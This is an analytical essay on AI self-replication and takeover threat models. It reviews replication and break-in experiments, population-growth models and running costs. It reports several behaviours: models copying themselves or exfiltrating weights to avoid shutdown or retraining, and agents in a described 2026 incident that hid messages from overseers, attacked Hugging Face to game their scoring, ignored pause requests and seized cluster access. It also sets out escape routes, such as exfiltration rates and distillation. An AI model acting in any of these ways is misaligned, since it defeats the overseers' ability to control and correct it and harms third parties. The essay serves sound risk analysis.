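The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60 per cent. Models did best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to start a copy on the new machine and to keep their access to it. The institute has not seen a model attempt to replicate spontaneously, and it considers the models it tested unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

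The chance of failure also grows with each stage. An AI that succeeded 60 per cent of the time at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not establish that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai connected 32 models to the same agent software and told each to replicate itself, without giving it a procedure. To succeed, an agent had to create a copy on another virtual machine, and the copy had to answer requests without depending on the original. Each model had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. One of them had only 14 billion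 weights, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10 per cent at 14 billion weights to 70 per cent at 123 billion.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had judged that their own models posed minimal risk. Pan and colleagues reply that results depend on the agent software around a model, which the companies had not described in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

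The obvious criticism is that the agents already had the access they needed. Pan and colleagues define self-replication as making a copy on a device that the AI "has access to", and Air and colleagues point out that this leaves out the work of breaking into the device. The agents could also already access their own weights. Most of the models were open ones whose weights anyone could download, so one more copy did little to help them survive. Choosing open models was sound, however, because an agent built on a closed model can copy only its supporting software. The new agent still sends every request to the developer's servers and stops working when the developer turns them off.

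Air and colleagues at Palisade Research included a break-in in their test. They placed an agent on one machine and told it to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered requests. The agents sometimes refused, and the headline success rates exclude those runs. The success rate across all runs has to be calculated separately, using the published counts.

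| Agent | Weights it copied | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

Whether to count the refusals depends on the threat. Refusals only weakly hinder a person who wants to launch a self-spreading agent, since anyone can retrain an open model to stop refusing. An AI acting on its own initiative would have no request to refuse, so the higher figures are the better guide to what it could do.

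The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 refers to installing a different model on a captured machine, not to copying Claude itself. Claude and GPT agents cannot access their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That model would be less capable than Claude, and there is no particular reason to expect it to share Claude's aims. A plan could survive the handover as instructions, provided that the new model followed them.

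The Qwen models copied themselves to other machines. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, before the researchers stopped it. The larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first target to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third.

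Companies give such tests less weight than they once did. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 safety policy no longer lists autonomous replication among the thresholds for its stricter tier of safeguards. OpenAI has moved replication to a research category that cannot delay a release.

### Whether models try to copy themselves

The UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts, but other researchers have reported models copying themselves unasked. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents on ordinary operational work, such as balancing the load on a service or keeping it running under a threat of termination. According to Air and colleagues, over half tried to replicate, and two of them, Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded every time. In one of Pan and colleagues' scenarios, an agent working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended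 to shut it down, and it copied itself first.

Air and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition.

The results differ mostly because researchers placed the models in different situations. A model has little reason to copy itself in a test with no threat and no operational pressure. The results from server clusters should also be discounted somewhat, because starting another copy is a normal response to heavy traffic, and an agent that does so may only be doing its job. The immortality premise concerns what happens when people try to switch an AI off, so the experiments with a shutdown or forced retraining are more relevant.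 They suggest that current models have no steady drive to survive but can act as if they had one when the situation gives them a reason.

### Guarded weights, scarce machines and defenders

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were easy. Each server had one simple weakness and lacked the layers of defence that companies normally use. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack, and every machine had suitable GPUs.

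None of these experiments included the security around a frontier model's weights. To escape, a model would have to get a very large file past the people and software guarding it. Copying the trillion-parameter model out over a fast link could take 14 minutes, but a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, the transfer would take 12 days, which gives the developer time to notice. These precautions work only if the AI has not already subverted the system that enforces them.

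Air and colleagues mention distillation as a possible way around the problem. A smaller model learns to imitate the larger one's outputs, so the original weights never have to leave. Hinton describes this kind of slow teaching for mortal machines. The smaller model would probably be less capable, and it might not acquire the larger model's aims, which are the reason for escaping.

An escaping AI would also need somewhere to run, and Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding servers that have GPUs, are reachable over the internet and are insecure enough to break into. Only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. The smaller Qwen models need one GPU, and Qwen3.5-122B ran on two. The trillion-parameter model would need its 14 GPUs working closely together, and owners usually monitor machines of that size. Finding suitable servers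 is getting easier because capable models are getting smaller and companies are installing more GPUs.

Self-copying can in principle be detected because it causes large file transfers, heavy GPU use and unfamiliar processes, but much legitimate AI work looks the same. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes that each replication takes with the median of ten days that organisations take to detect an intruder, as reported by the security company Mandiant in 2024. At the pace of the demonstration, a single chain could pass through nearly 270 machines in that time, if it found that many. But the median covers intrusions of every kind, including quiet ones. An intruder that occupies expensive GPUs around the clock delays the owner's own work, and someone is likely to investigate the delay.

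Nobody in these experiments tried to remove the copies. In a real outbreak, owners could disconnect their machines, cloud companies could close accounts, and software makers could fix the vulnerability that let the copies in. An AI would have to keep control of its machines while people were looking for it, and the UK institute found that models struggle to keep their access to a machine even in test environments that are simpler than real ones.

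### A few surviving copies

Air and colleagues take the opposing view. They argue that an agent that spreads by itself has no single point at which people can contain it, so "every copy must be disabled". They describe a scattered population of agents that nobody owns and nobody can easily shut down. A developer can stop all the copies on its own servers with one decision, but escaped copies would be on computers belonging to many owners in many countries, some of whom might not cooperate.

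The more copies an AI makes of itself, the harder it is to eliminate. Suppose defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding and removing each copy, independently of the others. If there are 100 copies, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 1,000 copies, at least one is almost certain to survive.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption of independence. Copies of one model run the same weights and often use the same methods, so what investigators learn from the first copy helps them find the rest. Fixing one common program could shut out hundreds of copies at once. But the copies in Air and colleagues' experiments were set up differently from one another, which would make a search harder, and a stored file that nobody is running gives off no signals. Completely removing a model that has spread widely is probably unrealistic.

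What the surviving copies could do matters more. An open model's weights already survive on many disks without any effort by the AI, and this has not given such models power over anyone. A single hidden copy has an advantage over a file on a disk because it can act, but it also has to find its next machine. At the 6 per cent success rate for the third target in the Qwen series, each new copy would take about 17 attempts on average, and every attempt risks exposing the AI.

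An AI that survives and waits may also fall behind newer models. Air and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, defenders after one year could use agents that complete tasks eight times as long as those a survivor that had not improved could manage. The survivor could catch up by stealing newer weights or persuading newer models to help, though each would require another break-in or another accomplice. A few copies that outlast the first response would give a patient AI a second chance, perhaps years later, but would not be much help to one that had to win within months.

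## Scalability: how far more copies mean more power

A few surviving copies have little power, so the fast takeover argument depends on there being a great many of them. It also depends on their combined power continuing to rise as their number grows, which is harder to establish.

### Counting the copies

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies comes from dividing the computing power that trained a model by what one copy needs to run:

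copy-seconds = *C* ÷ *r*

Here *C* is the number of calculations used in training, and *r* is the number per second that one copy needs to run. Engineers count them in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

In a footnote on Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives values adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of human-level AI by comparison with biology. Dividing *C* = 10³⁰ FLOP by *r* = 10¹⁴ FLOP per second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years. That is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each, over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces.

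Karnofsky assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, as a single model that can do anything a remote worker could. His value for *r* is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using her estimate would cut the population to about 30 million. His value for *C* is ten times what she expected to be available for a training run in 2036. He adds that a later arrival would make the population larger.

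A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP is enormous by present standards. It would take 80 million GPUs a year if each ran at about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as the GPUs that trained Llama 3 did. Meta's engineers wrote in 2026 about training on 100,000 GPUs. At the same speed, those would deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, enough to run 400,000 of Karnofsky's human-level copies.

A calculation for an actual model leads to the same conclusion. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token of training text, and generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight. The number of weights cancels out, so the computing power used to train a model can generate about three times as many tokens as the training text contained. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the same computing power could generate about 47 trillion. A copy that continuously writes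 10 tokens a second produces about 315 million a year, so 47 trillion tokens would be enough for about 150,000 copies for a year. To run 300 million copies at that speed, Meta would have needed a training run about 2,000 times as long.

Both results are somewhat high, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training models. But a copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 1,800, so 400,000 copies would work as many hours as nearly two million employees. That would make a very large company, but it is far smaller than the population Karnofsky's argument depends on, which would rival humanity's. Closing the gap would require more hardware, more efficient models or more capable copies.

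### Dividing up the work

The calculation also treats a copy as a worker and assumes that the work of all the copies adds up. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl explained why it may not. If a fraction *f* of a job can be split among *N* workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *N*)

Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, and 95 days of that work can be divided among several agents. Ten agents would finish in 14.5 days, 100 agents in just under 6 days, and 1,000 agents in 5 days and about 2 hours. The other five days of work must be done in sequence, so even 300 million copies couldn't finish the project more than 20 times faster than one agent.

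Amdahl's law limits how fast a group can finish one job, but not how many jobs it can do. A thousand agents can examine the software of a thousand companies at the same time, and almost none of the work has to be done in sequence. Having many copies therefore helps an AI most when it has many independent targets or many independent chances of a lucky find, and least when the steps of its plan depend on one another, such as finding a safe base, building equipment there and then using it.

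Workers on a shared job also have to keep one another informed. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks pointed out that a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that a fixed structure limiting which AI agents communicate with each other can keep this overhead down. In a strict hierarchy, a thousand agents need only 999 links, but the agent at the top depends on summaries of summaries.

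*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token use in teams built from a single model grows with the square of the number of agents. Performance in well-run teams first rises, as members correct one another, and then falls as redundant and conflicting arguments accumulate. Performance did not rise on problems in algebra and formal logic. The accuracy of one Llama model dropped by 27.45 per cent between one agent and eight.

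Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 101 copies answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the vote is right 60 per cent of the time and the other hundred copies have added nothing. Between these extremes, *N* estimates that all have the same correlation ρ with one another are worth

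*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones when someone averages them. At a correlation of 0.2 this never exceeds five, even for a million copies. Giving the copies different instructions and information can reduce the correlation, but they still share their training.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Whether a team of agents beats a single agent depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on a planning game in which each step limits the next. Teams whose agents exchanged messages as equals did 9.2 per cent better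 than a single agent on web research.

Kim and colleagues say the losses arise because agents in a team have to compress what they have learned into messages that leave things out, whereas a single agent has its whole history in one context. Extra agents tended to hurt performance on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time, because there was less left to gain and coordination still added overhead. Team structure also affected errors, which by the study's measure multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the results.

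The equal budgets make the comparison fair but limit what it shows about a takeover. Every agent that joined a team left less computing power for the rest, while a growing AI population would presumably gain hardware as it grew. The losses measure how much performance suffers when a task is split up, and a population with more computing power could absorb them. Kim and colleagues' formula for predicting performance also explains only about 37 per cent of the variation, though it picked the best team structure in 87 per cent of new cases.

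Poor organisation is another possible explanation for weak results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes a study by Cemri and colleagues of seven popular systems for running teams of agents. Across more than 200 tasks, teams often did barely better than single agents. Cemri and colleagues found 14 ways the teams failed, including unclear roles, information that never reached the agent that needed it, and stopping too early. Rewriting the instructions did not solve these problems, and the researchers concluded that the systems needed deeper changes.

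Newer models do perform better with more copies, but the gains diminish. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) analyse results that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents. Their fitted curves imply that going from one agent to 16 cut failures by 7 to 17 per cent on a test of writing working exploits for known software vulnerabilities, depending on how much reasoning the model did. On difficult web searches, the same increase cut failures by 27 to 60 per cent. They also cite work by Zhan and colleagues on reproducing software with up to 1,024 agents. The success rate there rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, so going from 512 to 1,024 agents added about as much as going from one to two.

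### Waiting for results

More copies can't shorten the wait for an experiment's result. If an experiment takes two weeks and the agents need its result to choose what to try next, a research programme has 26 rounds a year, whether ten agents run it or ten million. The larger group can test more ideas in each round if it has the equipment. In AI research the equipment is mostly chips, which the agents also run on, so they compete with their own experiments for computing power.

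Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI gets good only at what it can practise, and that for most work outside programming nobody has recorded anything to practise on. The internet is full of advice about running a company, but it contains few step-by-step records of someone doing it. He thinks simulations don't fill the gap, because automated researchers can't tell whether success in a simulation carries over to the real world. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a widely used test. Some of the information an AI needs, such as what customers will prefer, doesn't exist until the customers choose. If Reed is right, a data centre full of AI researchers might improve rapidly on its own tests while gaining little ability outside them.

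Reed argues this without offering measurements of his own. A system that learned very quickly from experience would need less practice, although he doubts that researchers could develop one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. A takeover might also depend on only a few skills. An agent usually finds out within seconds whether a hacking attempt worked, but in weapons research or manufacturing it has to wait for physical tests. Copies that companies had already deployed throughout the economy could gather the missing experience, but that would take years, and people would be watching them work.

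Large deployments offer some evidence that output grows more slowly than activity. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it was running roughly 30,000 agents at once internally but had found no sustained twofold acceleration it could attribute to AI. In the same month, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Amdahl's law would predict a gap of that size if coding made up a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest went no faster.

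Both results offer only limited reassurance. A speed-up of less than twofold could still matter a great deal if it lasted for years. Part of the delay comes from people who review code and decide what to release, and an AI working against its developers would skip those steps, though it would then have to find its own mistakes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together to attack a target that nobody had assigned to them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of their tasks were impossible. Agents that were stuck found they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages, and they began using it to communicate.

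*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what happened from the agents' records. It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the test was scored. Some 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

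Having many agents clearly helped. Once one agent had found a way in and another had confirmed it, hundreds stopped what they were doing to join, and the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent. Agents specialised, and a few coordinators handed out the work. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could use the result. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work.

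The agents also wasted a lot of effort duplicating and overwriting each other's work. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that one set of agents ignored requests to pause and blocked another's queue. Some agents refused to join on ethical grounds, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

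The agents' worst mistake was one they shared. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They carried on because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this. Agents that could have submitted an answer right away spent days on an attack that, according to OpenAI, did nothing for their scores. Most of them ran the same model and relied on the same paper, so a second opinion from another agent added little.

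The attack ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion largely with its own AI. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

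Other agents kept working inside OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the test runs, and a day later it linked them to the attack on Hugging Face. It then quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some of its training. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store after an outage at the start of July, it had wiped an earlier message board without understanding its importance, but the agents had a new one within days.

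OpenAI has software that monitors its models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The independent account has a weakness too, because Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors and ran on one of the two models that took part in the attack.

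The agents showed that several hundred copies can cooperate without anyone planning it, but they did not increase their own numbers. OpenAI had started all of them and paid for the machines, and the agents stopped when the runs ended.

### A population that grows by itself

Crawley and Tanaka ask under what conditions such a group could grow by its own efforts. Their model comes from ecology, where some animals survive only in groups above a certain size. Biologists call this the strong Allee effect. In the model, the population consists of active AI systems that can help add more. An existing agent counts once it is recruited, but a captured server or a stored file of weights counts only when it is used to run a working agent.

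The model has five quantities:

- *N* is the number of active agents.
- *p*(*N*) is the probability that a joint attempt to add agents succeeds.
- κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success.
- μ is the share of agents lost during one attempt, through shutdown, detection or lack of funds.
- τ is how long an attempt takes.

The population then changes at the rate

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N* [κ*p*(*N*) − μ]

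It grows if *p*(*N*) is greater than μ/κ. When every agent works alone, the chance of success is the same in a small population as in a large one. Growth then depends only on how capable each agent is. Cooperation changes this, because the chance of success rises with numbers. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions, which a larger group can explore further. This gives

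*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

where *p*₀ is the success rate at a tested population of *N*₀, and β measures how much cooperation helps. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting *p*(*N*) equal to μ/κ yields the critical population:

*N*crit = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀) ÷ (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, β is 0.035 and μ/κ is 0.2. Suppose the population loses a tenth of its agents during each attempt, and a success adds one new agent for every two already there. A population of 16 then shrinks by 5 per cent per attempt on average. Gains and losses balance at 463 agents, and any larger population grows. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would therefore see no danger, although 500 agents of the same kind could multiply.

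Growth above the threshold can still be slow, so a threshold alone does not make a takeover fast. With these values, a population of 1,000 would grow by about 1 per cent per attempt and need about 47 attempts to double. If each attempt took a day, doubling would take about a month and a half. Growth speeds up as the population gets larger.

The critical number is also very sensitive to its inputs. In the table below, the rows that vary β and μ/κ come from putting new numbers into the formula, and the last three rows are variants that Crawley and Tanaka calculated themselves. The two values of β are the lowest and highest from the exploit tests with GPT-5.6 Sol.

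| Change to the example | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| None | Above 463 |
| Cooperation helps less (β = 0.025) | Above about 1,780 |
| Cooperation helps more (β = 0.069) | Above about 88 |
| Losses double relative to gains (μ/κ = 0.4) | Above about 1.7 million |
| Useful work grows more slowly than numbers (as *N*^0.72) | Above about 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above about 550 |
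| Crowding reduces useful work beyond 1,500 agents | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

Very little of this rests on measurement. The success rates for 1, 4 and 16 agents were measured, but many curves would fit three points, and the tests did not involve adding agents to a population. The values of κ and μ are invented for illustration. Crawley and Tanaka say the model cannot show whether any current population is near a threshold. They call for developers to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled settings and measure how success at such tasks changes at each stage. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for teams on security tasks cover no more than 16 agents.

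Two of the basic model's assumptions favour growth. It holds κ constant, as if machines never ran short, whereas Air and colleagues expect suitable servers to be the main bottleneck for self-copying agents. It also holds μ constant, although a large population is easier to notice. Better AI models, however, would make growth easier, since a higher success rate for each agent lowers the threshold.

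The doubled loss rate in the table has by far the largest effect, which suggests that the outcome depends more on defenders than on the size of the population. But defenders can remove only the agents they have noticed. At OpenAI, the message board ran for 11 days before the company began to shut down the test runs, which it could do because it owned the machines.

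## Freedom from cost: what running an AI costs and who pays

OpenAI paid to run the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An AI that breaks with its developer has to earn money, steal computing power or find someone else to pay for it.

### Copying a file and running it

Copying a model costs almost nothing, and keeping the trillion-parameter model on a rented disk costs perhaps a few tens of dollars a month. Running it costs far more, because the chips must process the weights again for every token. An idle copy also costs money if it keeps its GPUs, since cloud companies usually charge by the hour whether or not the chips are in use.

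The calculations below assume that one GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, a round number in the range that cloud companies have charged for Nvidia's H100, a common 80-gigabyte GPU. Prices vary between suppliers and over time. The trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 of these GPUs, so it costs at least $35 an hour, or about $307,000 a year. A small model that fits on one GPU costs $60 a day, or about $21,900 a year.

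The first copy of a model costs the most to run. A chip that generates text spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and it can use each fetch to add a token to many copies' texts at once. Suppose a server with 20 GPUs costs $50 an hour and has enough memory left over for the key-value caches of 50 copies. Each copy then costs $1 an hour. Running a single fugitive copy of the same model would still cost at least $35 an hour.

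### Why the price figures disagree

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 7 per cent a year to a factor of 900, and one study finds that the best AI is getting more expensive. The results differ mostly because the studies hold different things constant.

The research organisation Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token of models that could match a given score on one of six benchmarks. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, the small model Phi 4 scored 53 per cent and cost $0.12 for the same number of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the price of GPT-4's performance on these questions fell 40-fold per year. Across all the benchmarks and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest drops came in the last year of the data, so they may not continue.

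A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses, and newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The estimated factor was 5.3 for the science questions, 11.7 for competition mathematics and 4.7 for software engineering, but the software engineering estimate used so few models that the data are also compatible with no improvement.

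Over the same period, the cost of running each benchmark with the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both findings can hold. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next gain in performance takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending.

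How much cost would limit a takeover depends on how capable the AI has to be. If a current model were capable enough, an AI could wait a few years and run that model for very little. But an AI that has to stay ahead of its opponents needs something close to the best model available, whose cost has been rising.

More recent data suggest that the decline has slowed. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a fixed level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Between January and July 2026 it did not fall. The 40 per cent figure is an average over the whole market, including models that a buyer seeking the lowest price would not choose. But even the lowest price for a model above a fixed level of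 capability fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the level.

Zhu could not establish whether a completed task had become cheaper. The only available counts of tokens per task came from the summer of 2026, and applying them to earlier months hides any change in how much a model writes. The resulting estimates range from a fall in cost per task to a rise, and Zhu withdrew an earlier per-task result in a November 2026 revision. Epoch AI was much more confident, reporting in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold per year. According to Zhu, the underlying estimate uses the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, across models and reasoning settings. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models selected this way, so they can neither confirm nor refute the estimate.

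| What is held constant | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, price per token (Epoch AI) | About three years to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times cheaper |
| Benchmark score, cost of the whole run (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Use of the best model, cost of the whole run (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3 to 18 times more expensive |
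| Capability, average price per token (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40 per cent cheaper |
| The model itself, price per token (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7 per cent cheaper |

The last row matters most for an AI that wants to preserve itself. Zhu finds that the price of a model hardly changes once it is on sale, and that prices fall almost entirely because new models enter the market, each better than older ones that sell for about the same. An AI that kept running its own weights would therefore miss most of the savings that others get by switching models. Faster chips and better software could still lower its running costs, though list prices may not reflect this. To get the rest of the savings, it would have to move its plans to a cheaper model, which might not share its aims.

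Part of the price decline also comes from competition between sellers, which doesn't help an AI that runs its own weights. Gundlach and colleagues try to isolate the technical part by looking only at open models, which any company can host, and then removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement is about threefold a year and comes from better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

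### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Whether an AI can earn a living depends on how its costs compare with the wages of people who do the same work, which the price of a benchmark run alone doesn't show. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this comparison in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), using a METR chart of the length of task that each of several agents could complete at each level of spending. He divides the cost of a task by the hours a skilled person would need for it.

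Human software engineers cost at least $120 an hour by this measure. At their most economical task length, agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 (OpenAI's o3). Each became much more expensive near the limit of its ability. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, and GPT-5's rose from $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks. On tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times as much as a person, and failed half the time.

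Ord finds moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially along with the time horizons. If so, a model may be able to do a job long before using it makes economic sense. He warns that METR only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and that the true costs may have been several times lower.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of agents relative to people, measured at each model's 50 per cent horizon, has not increased from one frontier model to the next. Horizons still doubled about every three months when it limited spending on each task to 1/32 of the human cost, which would be $3.75 an hour at the human wage Ord uses. On this view, heavy spending could extend horizons further but does not explain their growth. Redwood Research's result addresses the trend more directly than Ord's reading of a single chart,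 whose limitations he lists. Both conclusions are compatible with Ord's observation that the last stretch of an agent's ability is by far the most expensive.

### The cost of failure

An agent that fails has still used up computing power. Suppose that its risk of making a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of work, and that it has a 50 per cent time horizon of *h* hours. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

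success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If it has to start again from zero after every failure, it needs 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts on average. When an attempt costs *c* per hour of task length, the expected cost of one success is

*c* × *t* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

With a horizon of 12 hours, the multiplier is 2 for a 12-hour task, 16 for a 48-hour task and 1,024 for a 120-hour task, which is three working weeks. Lower prices do little to offset this growth. A tenfold drop in *c* would lengthen the longest task an agent could afford by less than 40 hours, whereas doubling the horizon to 24 hours would cut the multiplier for the three-week task from 1,024 to 32.

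The formula includes the full cost of every attempt, as if the agent discovered its mistakes only at the end. If the agent instead noticed each fatal mistake immediately and started again, the expected cost would be *c* × (*h* ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*h*) − 1), which for the 48-hour task is 5.4 times the cost of one full attempt.

Checkpoints help far more. If the agent divides the 48-hour task into 12 four-hour pieces, checks each piece and saves the result, it loses only four hours of work when a piece fails. Each piece has a multiplier of 2^(4/12), or 1.26, and so does the whole task, however long it is. Even if every check cost as much as an hour of work, the total would be only 1.6 times the cost of one attempt at the whole task.

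| Task length (horizon 12 hours) | Restart, mistakes found at the end | Restart, mistakes found at once | Checks every four hours, not counting their cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2 | 1.4 | 1.26 |
| 48 hours | 16 | 5.4 | 1.26 |
| 120 hours | 1,024 | 148 | 1.26 |

Success then depends on whether there is a reliable way to check the work. Software can often be checked by running tests. An agent that tries to deceive a landlord or hide a server can't test whether it has succeeded, and may learn that it failed only when the police arrive. Companies can pay people to review an agent's work, but an AI that is hiding from people would need other AIs to do this, and copies of the same model may overlook the same mistakes.

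Some failures also rule out a second attempt. An AI that gets caught can't undo that by returning to its last checkpoint, because the people who caught it will remember. So it would want a chance of success well above 50 per cent before trying. Under the same formula, an agent that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks reaches 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes.

The exponential form is itself in dispute. Ord proposed it in 2025 as a simple fit to METR's data, in which success fell with task length much as radioactive material decays. Gus Hamilton later reanalysed the data and found that a curve with a falling risk fits about as well, and Ord has accepted that Hamilton is probably right. In Hamilton's version,

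success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

where κ (kappa) describes how the risk changes during a task. A value of 1 gives the exponential curve. Below 1, an agent that has survived the first hours becomes less likely to fail in each later one. Hamilton estimates κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people, who learn the job as they do it.

With κ at 0.7, the multiplier for the 48-hour task drops from 16 to 6.2, and for the 120-hour task from 1,024 to 32. The two curves differ most for very long tasks, where there are hardly any measurements. Hamilton saw no sign that κ improves as models get larger, but he had few models to compare and treats the result with caution.

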